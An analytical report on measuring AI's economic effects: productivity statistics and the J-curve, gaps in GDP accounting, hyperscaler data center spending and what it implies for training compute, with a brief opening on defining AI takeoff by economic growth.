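In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, which became known as Solow's paradox. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) reports that US output per hour grew by 2.9 percent a year from 1947 to 1972, but by only 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1996. Growth then returned to 2.9 percent for about ten years. The information technology revolution had begun in the 1970s, so productivity growth took more than 20 years to pick up.

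Electricity took even longer. Power stations began to sell it in the early 1880s, but American factories saw their large productivity gains in the 1920s. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts. They gained much more once each machine had its own motor, because they could arrange the machines in the order the work was done, though that often required a new building. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, cites the historian Paul David's 1990 article on this case as an example of how much a technology's benefits depend on other investments.

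In both cases the technology worked long before the statistics changed. AI may spread faster because firms don't need new buildings to use it, but they still have to change how people work.

### The productivity J-curve

Economists split growth into its sources with a growth-accounting equation:

*y* = *αk* + (1 − *α*)*h* + *a*

Here *y* is the growth rate of output, *k* that of capital such as machines and buildings, and *h* that of hours worked. *α* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and the rest goes to workers. *a* is the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), which statisticians calculate as the output growth left over after subtracting the contributions of capital and hours.

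Suppose output grows by 3 percent, capital by 4 percent and hours by 1 percent, and *α* is one third. Capital then accounts for 1.33 points of growth and hours for 0.67 points, which leaves 1 point for TFP. Output per hour grows by about 2 percent, half from more capital per hour worked and half from TFP.

The equation is inaccurate when firms build capital that statisticians don't measure. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) calls this intangible capital, which includes trained staff, redesigned processes and new business models. For example, a firm with 100 employees who each make goods worth $100,000 a year might take five of them off production for a year to redesign its work around AI. The new processes later raise production by 2 percent.

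| | Before | During the redesign | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees making goods | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Employees redesigning the work | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Goods (counted as output) | $10 million | $9.5 million | $10.2 million |
| New processes, valued at cost (not counted) | $0 | $0.5 million | $0 |
| Actual output | $10 million | $10 million | $10.2 million |
| Measured change in productivity | | −5% | +7.4% |
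| Actual change in productivity | | 0% | +2% |

Two measurement errors make measured productivity fall first and then overshoot, which gives the curve its J shape. During the redesign, the statistics include the five employees' hours but not what they made. Syverson points out that an office built by the same five people would have counted as investment. Afterwards, the new processes are capital that helps to make the goods, but *k* leaves them out, so TFP includes gains that the firm paid half a million dollars for.

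The first error lowers measured growth only while intangible investment is growing faster than the rest of output. If the firm kept five people on redesign permanently, its measured productivity would drop once and then grow normally.

These errors can be large and last a long time. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors calculated that US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure when they included the intangible capital that goes with computer hardware and software. Syverson adds that for other technologies the period of understatement could last well over a decade. If AI follows the same path, measured productivity could remain weak into the late 2030s even while firms change a great deal.

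### Evidence from firms

Studies of individual tasks mostly find that AI helps. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), explains why such gains may not make a whole firm equally more productive. A programmer who writes code 10 percent faster doesn't make the firm 10 percent more productive if the code then waits just as long for review. In March, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* that Goldman Sachs had found a gain of around 30 percent in two specific uses of AI but no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy.

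Some evidence from whole firms fits the J-curve. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at US firms, who said AI had already raised productivity and would raise it further. The measured gains were smaller than the executives perceived. This may be because executives notice better processes that the accounts leave out. But people also overestimate how much AI helps them, as Anthropic's employees probably did when they reported their coding uplift. The survey can't separate the two explanations.

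The main evidence against the J-curve is that measured US productivity hasn't dipped, and has grown faster since 2022 than it did in the 2010s. Something else may have hidden the dip, or the dip may be too small to see because most firms have hardly begun to reorganise. Baslandze and colleagues describe adoption as widespread but shallow, and an employee who uses a chatbot to tidy emails isn't building much intangible capital. For the typical firm, light use seems to explain AI's slow appearance in the figures better than hidden investment does. The J-curve is more likely to apply to the few companies that spend heavily on AI.

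The theory is also hard to refute with national data, because slow growth fits the first part of the curve and fast growth fits the second. Syverson says it is too early to know with much precision where the US is on the curve. Data on what firms spend on training, consultants and reorganisation would test the theory better. If it is right, this spending should rise before productivity does, and the firms that spend most should later gain most.

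### Nvidia's missing $30,000

Some of AI's contribution is also missing from US GDP because of how Nvidia's chips are made and sold. Nvidia designs the chips in the US, but contractors such as TSMC in Taiwan manufacture them. Foreign companies then buy the chips from Nvidia, build them into servers, and sell the servers to American data centers. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) gives the example of a chip that costs Nvidia $10,000 to have made. Nvidia sells it for $40,000, and the data center pays $50,000 for it as part of a server.

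Nvidia has added $30,000 of value in the US, and foreign companies have added $20,000. Statisticians calculate GDP as domestic spending plus exports minus imports, which should give $30,000 for this chip. It actually gives zero:

| | Correct treatment | Actual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the data center | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
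| Contribution to US GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

Epoch AI checked each category where the $30,000 might have been recorded. The chip was never in the US before Nvidia sold it, so customs officers recorded no export of goods. TSMC doesn't pay for Nvidia's designs, so there was no export of intellectual property. Merchanting covers goods that US firms buy and resell abroad unaltered, but Nvidia's contractors package and test the chips before Nvidia resells them. Taiwan's statisticians also correctly leave out Nvidia's margin, because it isn't Taiwanese. The money therefore appears in no country's GDP.

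This omission has lowered measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. The estimate uses Nvidia's US operating income as a stand-in for the missing value, because nobody records the transactions. For comparison, US GDP grew at an annual rate of 1.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026. If Nvidia's profits kept growing at the same exponential rate, the shortfall would reach almost two percentage points a year by the end of 2028, though competition could reduce Nvidia's margins long before then. The omission lowers measured growth only while Nvidia's share of the economy is rising.

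An alternative measure, gross domestic income, adds up wages, profits and taxes and does include Nvidia's earnings. But it misses other income, including some that people don't report to tax authorities, and it was 0.9 percent lower than GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Reliable figures for gross domestic income also take longer to arrive. International guidelines from 2025 would bring Nvidia's missing earnings into GDP by treating its foreign sales as US exports. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles GDP, took five years to apply the previous update to the guidelines.

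The error makes GDP a poor measure of AI's contribution to the economy, but it matters little for safety planning. The missing information is easy to find in Nvidia's quarterly profit reports, and the error concerns the production of chips, not their use.

### Work that leaves the market

AI can also reduce the spending that GDP records when it replaces a service that a firm used to buy. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* gives the example of a company that pays an outside provider $10,000 for human-resources work and then does the same work itself with $10 of AI tokens. The work still gets done, but recorded spending falls by $9,990.

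Price indexes could correct for this if they showed that the work had become cheaper. But statisticians have no unit of legal advice or consulting to count, so they mostly divide a service industry's receipts by an index of its prices. If clients use AI to draft their simple contracts and take only the difficult ones to a lawyer, the average legal bill goes up. Statisticians may then record higher prices and lower output even though clients have more contracts than before.

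The $9,990 is the loss on one transaction, not for the whole economy. The company can spend its savings on something else and the provider's staff can find other work, both of which would add to GDP. The example is still a good reason not to expect a simple relationship between what AI does and GDP. SemiAnalysis estimates that current AI could help with or automate tasks that cost about $1.5 trillion in labor, but it stresses that this is not an estimate of missing output.

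### A separate GDP for AI

In *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), Korinek and McKelvey try to measure the AI sector directly. They imagine all US data centers and AI labs on an island that imports electricity and labor and exports AI services. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it imports.

They start with the electricity that AI data centers use, work out how many chip-hours it could power, and multiply by the price of renting those chips. This gives $219 billion of computing in 2025. Nobody outside the labs knows how it is divided, so they assume that half goes to research and training and half to serving users. They then assume that AI services sell for 1.5 times the cost of the computing behind them:

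| 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Training and research | 109.6 |
| AI services | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labor | −11.3 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

At about $250 billion, the AI sector was roughly the size of the US airline industry, and it had grown by 145 percent in a year. Official GDP already includes most of this amount. Some of it is counted under headings such as cloud computing and software, and when a company uses AI to make something else, the AI's value is part of the final product's price.

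Adjusting for quality makes the growth rate much larger. Korinek and McKelvey tracked the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance and found that the price of a given level of AI output fell by 94 percent a year, so a dollar bought about 16 times as much as a year earlier. Spending on computing for users rose 2.4-fold, so the quantity of AI output rose about 39-fold (2.4 × 16). Training improved more slowly, since better algorithms only tripled what a unit of computing could achieve each year. Combining the two, AI production grew by over 2,000 percent a year.

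Statisticians already adjust for quality when they measure computers and cars. The economics blog Conversable Economist objects that such adjustments reflect what a product can do rather than what buyers think it is worth. Making a model faster and more capable may add a lot of value up to a point and little after that, so value needn't rise by 2,000 percent when capability does.

This objection seems right, judging by the paper's own figures. In 2023 prices, AI GDP reached $31 trillion in 2025, about as much as the US economy produced. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. People use AI for many trivial tasks because it has become so cheap, and valuing those tasks at the old price overstates their importance.

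Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain. They estimate that US growth would have been four percentage points higher in 2025 if all the improvement had passed into final products, but they call this an upper bound and don't claim that today's measurement errors change the headline figures much. They are more worried about a future in which AI replaces human labor across the economy. The price of AI might then fall more slowly, and growth that had been invisible could appear in GDP abruptly.

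A planner could use the unadjusted $250 billion as a rough check on the labs' reported revenue. The 2,000 percent figure mainly combines the number of chips, their efficiency and the falling price of a given benchmark score. It describes technical progress in economic units, so it shouldn't count as independent economic evidence that AI is advancing.

### The third quarter of 2026

Official productivity figures have recently looked much stronger. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported on 5 November that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first estimated an annual growth rate of 3.6 percent in output per hour outside farming for that quarter. On 8 December, BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised the figure to 4.9 percent, the highest in six years.

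| Measure | First estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity, annual rate | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| Productivity, change from a year earlier | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Manufacturing productivity, annual rate | 0.3% | −0.5% |

Like a run rate, an annual rate scales a short period up to a year, so it magnifies small errors. Before annualizing, productivity rose by about 1.2 percent during the quarter, compared with 0.9 percent in the first estimate. That revision was enough to change a good quarter into an exceptional one. Almost all of it came from new data on output, which raised the estimated size of the economy by 0.3 percent.

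A foundation that had agreed to change its strategy when productivity growth passed 4 percent would not have acted in November but would have in December. Three months earlier, it would have seen a first estimate of 1.4 percent for the second quarter. Growth measured from a year earlier is much steadier, but at 2.4 percent it is only slightly above the average of 2.2 percent a year since 1947.

Larger revisions can come years later. In the autumn of 2024, BEA revised its data back to 2018, which raised estimated productivity growth since late 2019 by about 0.2 percentage points a year. A Cleveland Fed statistical model estimates whether the US is in a period of high or low productivity growth. Before the revision, it indicated low growth. With the revisions and one more quarter of data, it gave a 41 percent probability of high growth.

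### Reasons not to credit AI

Output in the third quarter rose at a rate of 4.9 percent while hours worked didn't change. AI could have caused this by letting firms produce more with the same staff, but so could other factors. An economist quoted in Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) points to heavy investment in equipment and research, and to workers who have stayed in their jobs longer and become better at them.

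The timing also suggests that AI did not start the current period of faster productivity growth. Syverson dates its beginning to the middle of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Since then productivity has grown by about 2.2 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s. He notes that people were changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates when the faster growth began. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, likewise concludes that the recent improvement probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. AI could still have started to contribute since.

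*Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) uses growth accounting to break down the 2.5 percent annual growth in US business output per hour from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2026. More capital, and more intensive use of capital and other inputs, contributed 1.3 points, nearly double their earlier contribution. TFP contributed 0.7 points, barely more than the 0.5 points of 2005 to 2022 and far below the 2 points of the computer boom from 1996 to 2004. Changes in workers' skills and experience contributed the remaining half a point or so.

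Some of that capital is data centers and their chips. Building them can raise labor productivity before any customer has found a good use for AI. TFP therefore better measures whether AI is making the economy more efficient, and it has hardly changed so far.

If AI were responsible, the industries that use it most should also have improved most. The evidence is mixed:

- Syverson finds that productivity sped up more in sectors with more AI, but the relationship is weak enough to be chance. Without retail, which improved a lot while using little AI, it is more than twice as strong.
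- Li finds that professional services contributed more to growth than before the pandemic, but that information, finance and education, which also use a lot of AI, did not.
- Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find faster growth in industries with more AI, but AI use explains little of the improvement in the total. Industries that make up about 64 percent of the economy contributed nothing to it on balance.
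- *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* links AI to higher productivity in its main model, but the result becomes weaker under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

The most suggestive figure comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centers. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose by 13.7 percent in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy. The sector's productivity was already growing quickly before generative AI, by an average of 7.7 percent a year since 2010, so only about six points of the rise are unusual. Because the sector employs just 1.8 percent of workers, those six points add about 0.1 points to national productivity growth when weighted by employment.

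AI has probably raised US productivity somewhat, mostly because companies are investing so much in it. Nobody can yet show that the use of AI explains more than a small part of the recent growth.

### How many quarters it would take to tell

The time needed to detect faster growth depends on the size of the increase relative to the noise. As a rough assumption, suppose quarterly growth rates typically differ from their trend by 2.5 percentage points. The average of *n* quarters then has a standard error of 2.5/√*n*, so a rise of *d* points stands out by two standard errors only if *n* is at least (5/*d*)².

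| Rise in trend growth | Quarters needed |
|---|---|
| 0.7 points (Syverson's estimate of the recent rise) | 51 |
| 1 point (lower end of past technology booms) | 25 |
| 1.5 points (upper end of past technology booms) | 11 |
| 5 points (lower end of some AI boosters' claims) | 1 |

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that people know the old trend and the date of the change, but it agrees fairly well with experience. The Cleveland Fed's model switches between trends of 1.3 and 3.0 percent, and the formula gives about nine quarters for that 1.7-point difference. The model, which also uses data on wages and consumption, would have detected the changes of 1997 and 2005 within about two years. It has given false alarms too, mostly around recessions.

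On Li's figures, growth since the start of 2023 has been one percentage point higher than in 2005 to 2022. Confirming a rise of that size would take 25 quarters of data, which means waiting until early 2029. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), which used data to the end of 2025, was similarly inconclusive. Its model put the probability of a high-growth period at 57 percent based on labor productivity and 21 percent based on TFP. When the Fed's economists ran the model on data ending in 1997, the result was also inconclusive, although the computer boom was already under way.

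An ordinary technology boom would therefore be visible in productivity figures only after roughly three to six years. The economic explosion some forecasters expect would be visible within a quarter or two, plus five weeks for the first estimate and another five for the revision. Productivity figures are therefore useful for testing claims that AI has already transformed the economy, but they give no warning of a danger that arrives before the growth does.

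Even confirming an acceleration wouldn't show that AI caused it. Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether productivity grows faster in industries highly exposed to AI than in the rest, while allowing for the possibility that their trends may have differed anyway. As of July 2026, they found that the trends had remained fairly consistent.

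## Does spending on data centers predict the computing power used to train AI?

Capital spending on data centers comes well before any effect on productivity, and it can rise before the model it makes possible exists. But there are many steps between paying for chips and finishing a training run, and each can change how much computing power is used to train the model.

### How far ahead companies have to order

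The more computing power a company wants, the earlier it has to order. Epoch AI estimates the typical time from planning an investment to using it:

| What the company needs | Scale of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
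| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

By these estimates, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. Some companies build much faster. xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days.

Reported capex gives less notice than these lead times suggest, because companies spend much of it on servers, which are among the last things installed in a data center. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Google as saying that servers and networking equipment made up about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If Google gets new servers running within three to six months, only the other 35 percent, which it spent on data centers, gives a year or more of notice. Planners who want more notice have to look at companies' spending forecasts (guidance), purchase contracts or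 construction sites.

### What companies are spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. In October they forecast spending $720 billion to $740 billion for the full year, up from a forecast of about $640 billion in January. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, unless AI companies agree to slow down.

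Other totals differ partly because they cover different companies. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that also includes Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) extends the past trend for five US companies, and Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives the consensus forecast.

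| Source | Companies | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company guidance | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta | $720–740 billion | More than in 2026 |
| Epoch AI | The same four and Oracle | $770 billion | Over $1 trillion |
| Vanguard | Hyperscalers | $777 billion | About $1.1 trillion |
| TrendForce | Nine US and Chinese companies | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion |

The consensus forecast then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030, which implies that the rapid growth will end after 2027.

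Company filings broadly support the totals. Some companies include finance leases in the capex they announce and others don't, so Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* takes cash spending and new leases directly from the filings. By that measure, the five companies spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, close to the $155.1 billion Epoch AI had projected in February. Fitzgerald's totals imply about $133 billion for four companies in the same quarter. Oracle and the treatment of leases probably explain most of the difference.

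Purchase commitments reach further into the future. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's filing lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing capacity and related infrastructure. About half of this falls due after 2030, and only $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months from October 2026. The 12-month figure is more useful. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, and its spending is growing fourfold a year. If that growth continued, Anthropic would spend roughly $100 billion over those 12 months, about 70 percent of which it has already committed to.

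Adding Anthropic's commitments to the hyperscalers' capex would count some computing power twice, because some of Anthropic's payments will be rent for data centers that Amazon and Google have built.

### How labs divide their computing power

Only a small part of a lab's computing power goes into the training run that produces a finished model. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its spending on computing in 2024, using press reports of documents for investors:

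| Use | Spending |
|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | About $0.5 billion |
| Other research and development | About $4.5 billion |
| Serving customers | $1.8 billion |

The second row includes experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. The split is approximate because the documents included projections for the last quarter and Epoch AI had to guess how many years OpenAI spread some research costs over.

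Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for two Chinese companies that had published their accounts. Final runs took 22.6 percent of research spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. MiniMax's share fits the idea that companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked elsewhere, but Z.ai's share is only slightly above OpenAI's. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

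Serving customers still seems to take a minority of a lab's computing budget. According to its accounts, Anthropic spent a little over a quarter of its computing budget on this in the first half of 2026, about the same share as OpenAI's 26 percent in 2024.

### From $730 billion to one training run

These shares make it possible to estimate the largest training run that a year of capex would support. The calculation has six steps:

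1. Convert dollars into chips. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents, where a chip that can do twice as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as two. Amazon's New Carlisle data center, which Anthropic uses, cost about $35 billion and has the power of roughly 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is $50,000 for each, including the building.
2. Take one leading lab's share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI chips at 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025.
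3. Take the share for research and training, which was 74 percent at OpenAI in 2024. A low estimate is the 50 percent that Korinek and McKelvey assumed for the whole sector.
4. Take the share of research that goes to final runs, between 10 and 23 percent.
5. Take the share of the largest run. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI's middle values are about 63,000 chips running for 122 days at $2.12 an hour each. This comes to $390 million, or nearly 80 percent of OpenAI's spending on final runs.
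6. Convert chips into calculation. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second at the precision Denain and Wu use. They assume that training achieves 15 to 35 percent of the maximum in its main phase.

The calculation starts from the midpoint of the four companies' guidance for 2026. The result is in FLOP, the single arithmetic operations researchers use to measure training compute.

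| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | $730 billion | $730 billion | $730 billion |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $60,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| One lab's share | 10% | 12.5% | 15% |
| Research and training | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Final runs | 10% | 10% | 23% |
| Largest run | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Share of maximum speed | 15% | 30% | 35% |
| Largest run in FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 5.2 × 10²⁷ |

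In the middle case, $730 billion buys 14.6 million H100-equivalents. The lab gets 1.8 million of them, and its largest training run uses the equivalent of 110,000 for a full year, or less than 1 percent of the 14.6 million.

The price of $50,000 per chip looks reasonable for the industry as a whole. The global stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so companies added about 13 million. Five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the stock at the end of the year, according to Epoch AI. If they also bought 71 percent of the new chips, their capex of nearly half a trillion dollars comes to about $50,000 per chip, though some of that spending had nothing to do with AI.

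The high estimate is more than 30 times the low one. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the same capex could correspond to a run less than a third the size of Grok 4's or ten times its size. Counting older chips would raise all three estimates, by about half if the stock triples again. Capex can't show whether a lab will pass a particular level of training compute, such as one set by law.

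### Growth is also hard to predict

Capex might predict growth in training compute better than it predicts the size of a training run, because any share that stays constant cancels out of the growth rate. Hyperscaler capex has grown 70 percent a year, and Epoch AI estimates that chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates imply that new capacity grows 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3), close to the 2.5-fold growth that Epoch AI has observed since 2024.

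Training compute for frontier language models, however, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The periods don't match exactly, but the gap is too large for that to explain. Labs grew faster than the industry by renting a larger share of the world's chips and using more of their capacity for training.

The top AI labs can't expand their computing power faster than the world total forever. In Epoch AI's illustration, the top two labs start with 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and grow fourfold a year while the total grows threefold. Within five years they use about 80 percent of it. After that, their growth depends on how fast the whole industry builds. To keep growing fourfold a year, capital spending would have to more than double every year from a starting point of perhaps $1 trillion.

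Labs have more room to reallocate computing within their own budgets. OpenAI's final training runs used about 7 percent of its computing budget in 2024. In principle, it could have made them 14 times as large without renting another chip, by stopping everything else. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that equals more than a year and a half of growth, so training runs could keep growing for some time after capex stopped growing.

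A company's spending on computing can rise while the computing power used to train its flagship model falls. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final training run used less computing power than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's research spending on computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI had found that it could get more from additional training after the main run, and competition left little time to scale up that additional training.

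### Spending that adds no training compute

Higher prices raise capex without adding chips. *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Meta raised its guidance last spring because components and data centers had become more expensive. Memory now makes up 63 percent of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52 percent in early 2024, so its price has a large effect on the total. TrendForce recently raised its forecast of capex growth in 2027 from 50 to 60 percent, which adds nearly $100 billion. That money would buy no extra computing power if it all went to price increases.

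Late deliveries, by contrast, lower spending figures. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending guidance by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity, though its demand for computing power hadn't changed. Even chips that have arrived take time to install. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two.

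Electricity shortages can also delay orders. Futurum's *AI Capex 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft couldn't fulfil $80 billion of orders for its Azure cloud because it lacked power.

Labs divide their working chips between serving customers and research. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. If labs meet that demand, a smaller share of new capacity will go to training. However, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that labs often have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will want. A lab that overestimates demand may use the spare chips for research. Weak sales could therefore increase training compute for a while, even though a planner who watched only revenue would expect it to fall.

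Some data center construction never appears in the hyperscalers' capex. Meta, for example, is paying only 20 percent of the $41 billion cost of data centers in Louisiana and Texas, which it will rent starting in 2028 and 2029. Other investors are paying the remaining $33 billion, which will also add to the computing power Meta can use.

Commitments are less firm than spending because a buyer may be able to cancel or renegotiate them. About 30 percent of Anthropic's infrastructure contracts don't require it to pay for unused capacity, so it may be able to do this with those contracts.

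### Watching the construction sites

Data centers are too large to hide, so outsiders can measure them directly, and prices and accounting rules don't affect these measurements. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and construction schedule. According to *AI data centers*, Epoch AI's database covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years.

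The record for the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, Epoch AI reported in June 2026. It also listed the records it expected next:

| Date | Data center | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| July 2026 (forecast) | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million |
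| October 2027 (forecast) | Google Goodnight | 2.0 million |
| January 2028 (forecast) | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million |

The forecasts imply a slowdown. From July 2026 to January 2028, the record would grow 3.4-fold, doubling about every ten months. If it kept doubling every seven months, it would reach 6.5 million by January 2028. There would be no new record for more than a year after Colossus 2. Capex totals are still rising quickly and don't show this slowdown.

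The slowdown might not affect training much. More than half of the world's AI computing power is outside the database, another company could build as fast as xAI did, and a lab can spread one training run over several sites. Satellite images also can't show who is using the chips or for what. Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which xAI built, and the deal moved around 300,000 H100-equivalents from one lab to the other without any visible change to the building.

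### Whether financing will limit computing power

If lenders stopped financing data centers, announced plans would be a poor guide to future capacity. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) tests this with a $50 billion building plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since provided or promised almost all of the money as debt.

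About $34.5 billion of it is for Google's AI chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has promised to cover some of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that debt pays 5.75 percent interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such support and pays 8.5 percent. Part of the difference exists because the supported lenders are also repaid first, so Broadcom's promise lowers the interest rate by at most 2.75 percentage points.

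The other $15.2 billion is for five data centers. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent them and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the risk that Fluidstack stops paying rent.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power at the frontier. The $4.5 billion lent without Broadcom's backing is good evidence for this, because those investors accepted the risk of lending to a young company. But it was only 13 percent of the money for chips, and the rest depended on Broadcom, which can't guarantee unlimited amounts.

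Three smaller cloud companies have more reason to worry about capital. The Information introduced a panel of their executives by arguing that capital, not computing power, is becoming the main bottleneck. It cites a McKinsey projection that data centers could need 156 gigawatts by 2030. At Nvidia's estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt, this would cost more than $7 trillion.

The hyperscalers are also running out of spare cash. The four companies' free cash flow, the money left from operations after capex, fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. The four can still borrow, so a lack of cash will probably not stop the data center openings planned for 2027. Growth after that will depend much more on whether lenders expect AI to be profitable.

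### How much warning, and of what

Quarterly capex reports give only a few months of warning. Companies reported their third-quarter spending at the end of October 2026. Servers they bought in the middle of that quarter would start running between mid-November and mid-February. A final run like GPT-4.5's, which took 90 to 165 days, could then finish between February and July 2027. A planner would have learned of the spending three and a half to nine months before the model was ready, and somewhat longer before its release. By contrast, construction sites give one to two years of notice before training can begin.

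Data center spending gives warning of new computing capacity, but a lab may not use that capacity for training. Capacity alone also doesn't determine how capable a model will be, because better algorithms let labs achieve more with the same chips. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and that algorithms were becoming five times as efficient each year at the start of 2026. At those rates, effective compute, which combines the two, grows 13-fold a year. Computing power accounts for 37 percent of that growth on a logarithmic scale, and capex gives no direct information about the rest, which comes from algorithms.

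Slower growth in computing power could still delay AI progress considerably if progress in algorithms also depends on computing power, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applied a model based on this assumption to OpenAI's projection of its computing power. It estimated that AI would be able to do month-long software tasks with 80 percent reliability seven years later than if the simple trend continued. The estimate assumes that AI doesn't start improving its own software fast enough to make up for the missing chips, but many safety plans are meant to prepare for AI doing so.

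A fall in data center construction therefore suggests that AI progress will slow about two years later, but it is a poor reason to postpone safety work before then. If construction rises, that gives planners reason to prepare for larger training runs, and they can start as soon as the sites appear in satellite images, before the spending appears in company accounts.

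## Is economic impact a better guide to danger than measured capability?

Satellite images of construction sites can show that larger training runs are coming, but not whether the resulting models will be dangerous. Some researchers judge danger by what a model can do in tests. Others think tests exaggerate the danger, and that AI becomes dangerous only as it gains influence over the real economy. If danger does depend on economic influence, a planner could reasonably wait for wide adoption or faster economic growth before taking emergency measures. But if test results are the better guide, it might be too late to do anything by then.

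### Defining takeoff by growth

Takeoff is the period in which AI's influence on the world goes from small to overwhelming. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries and fast if it lasted minutes to days. But people had not agreed on how to tell when a takeoff had started or finished. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test: takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

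Output now grows by about 3 percent a year. To double in four years, it would have to grow by 19 percent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards.

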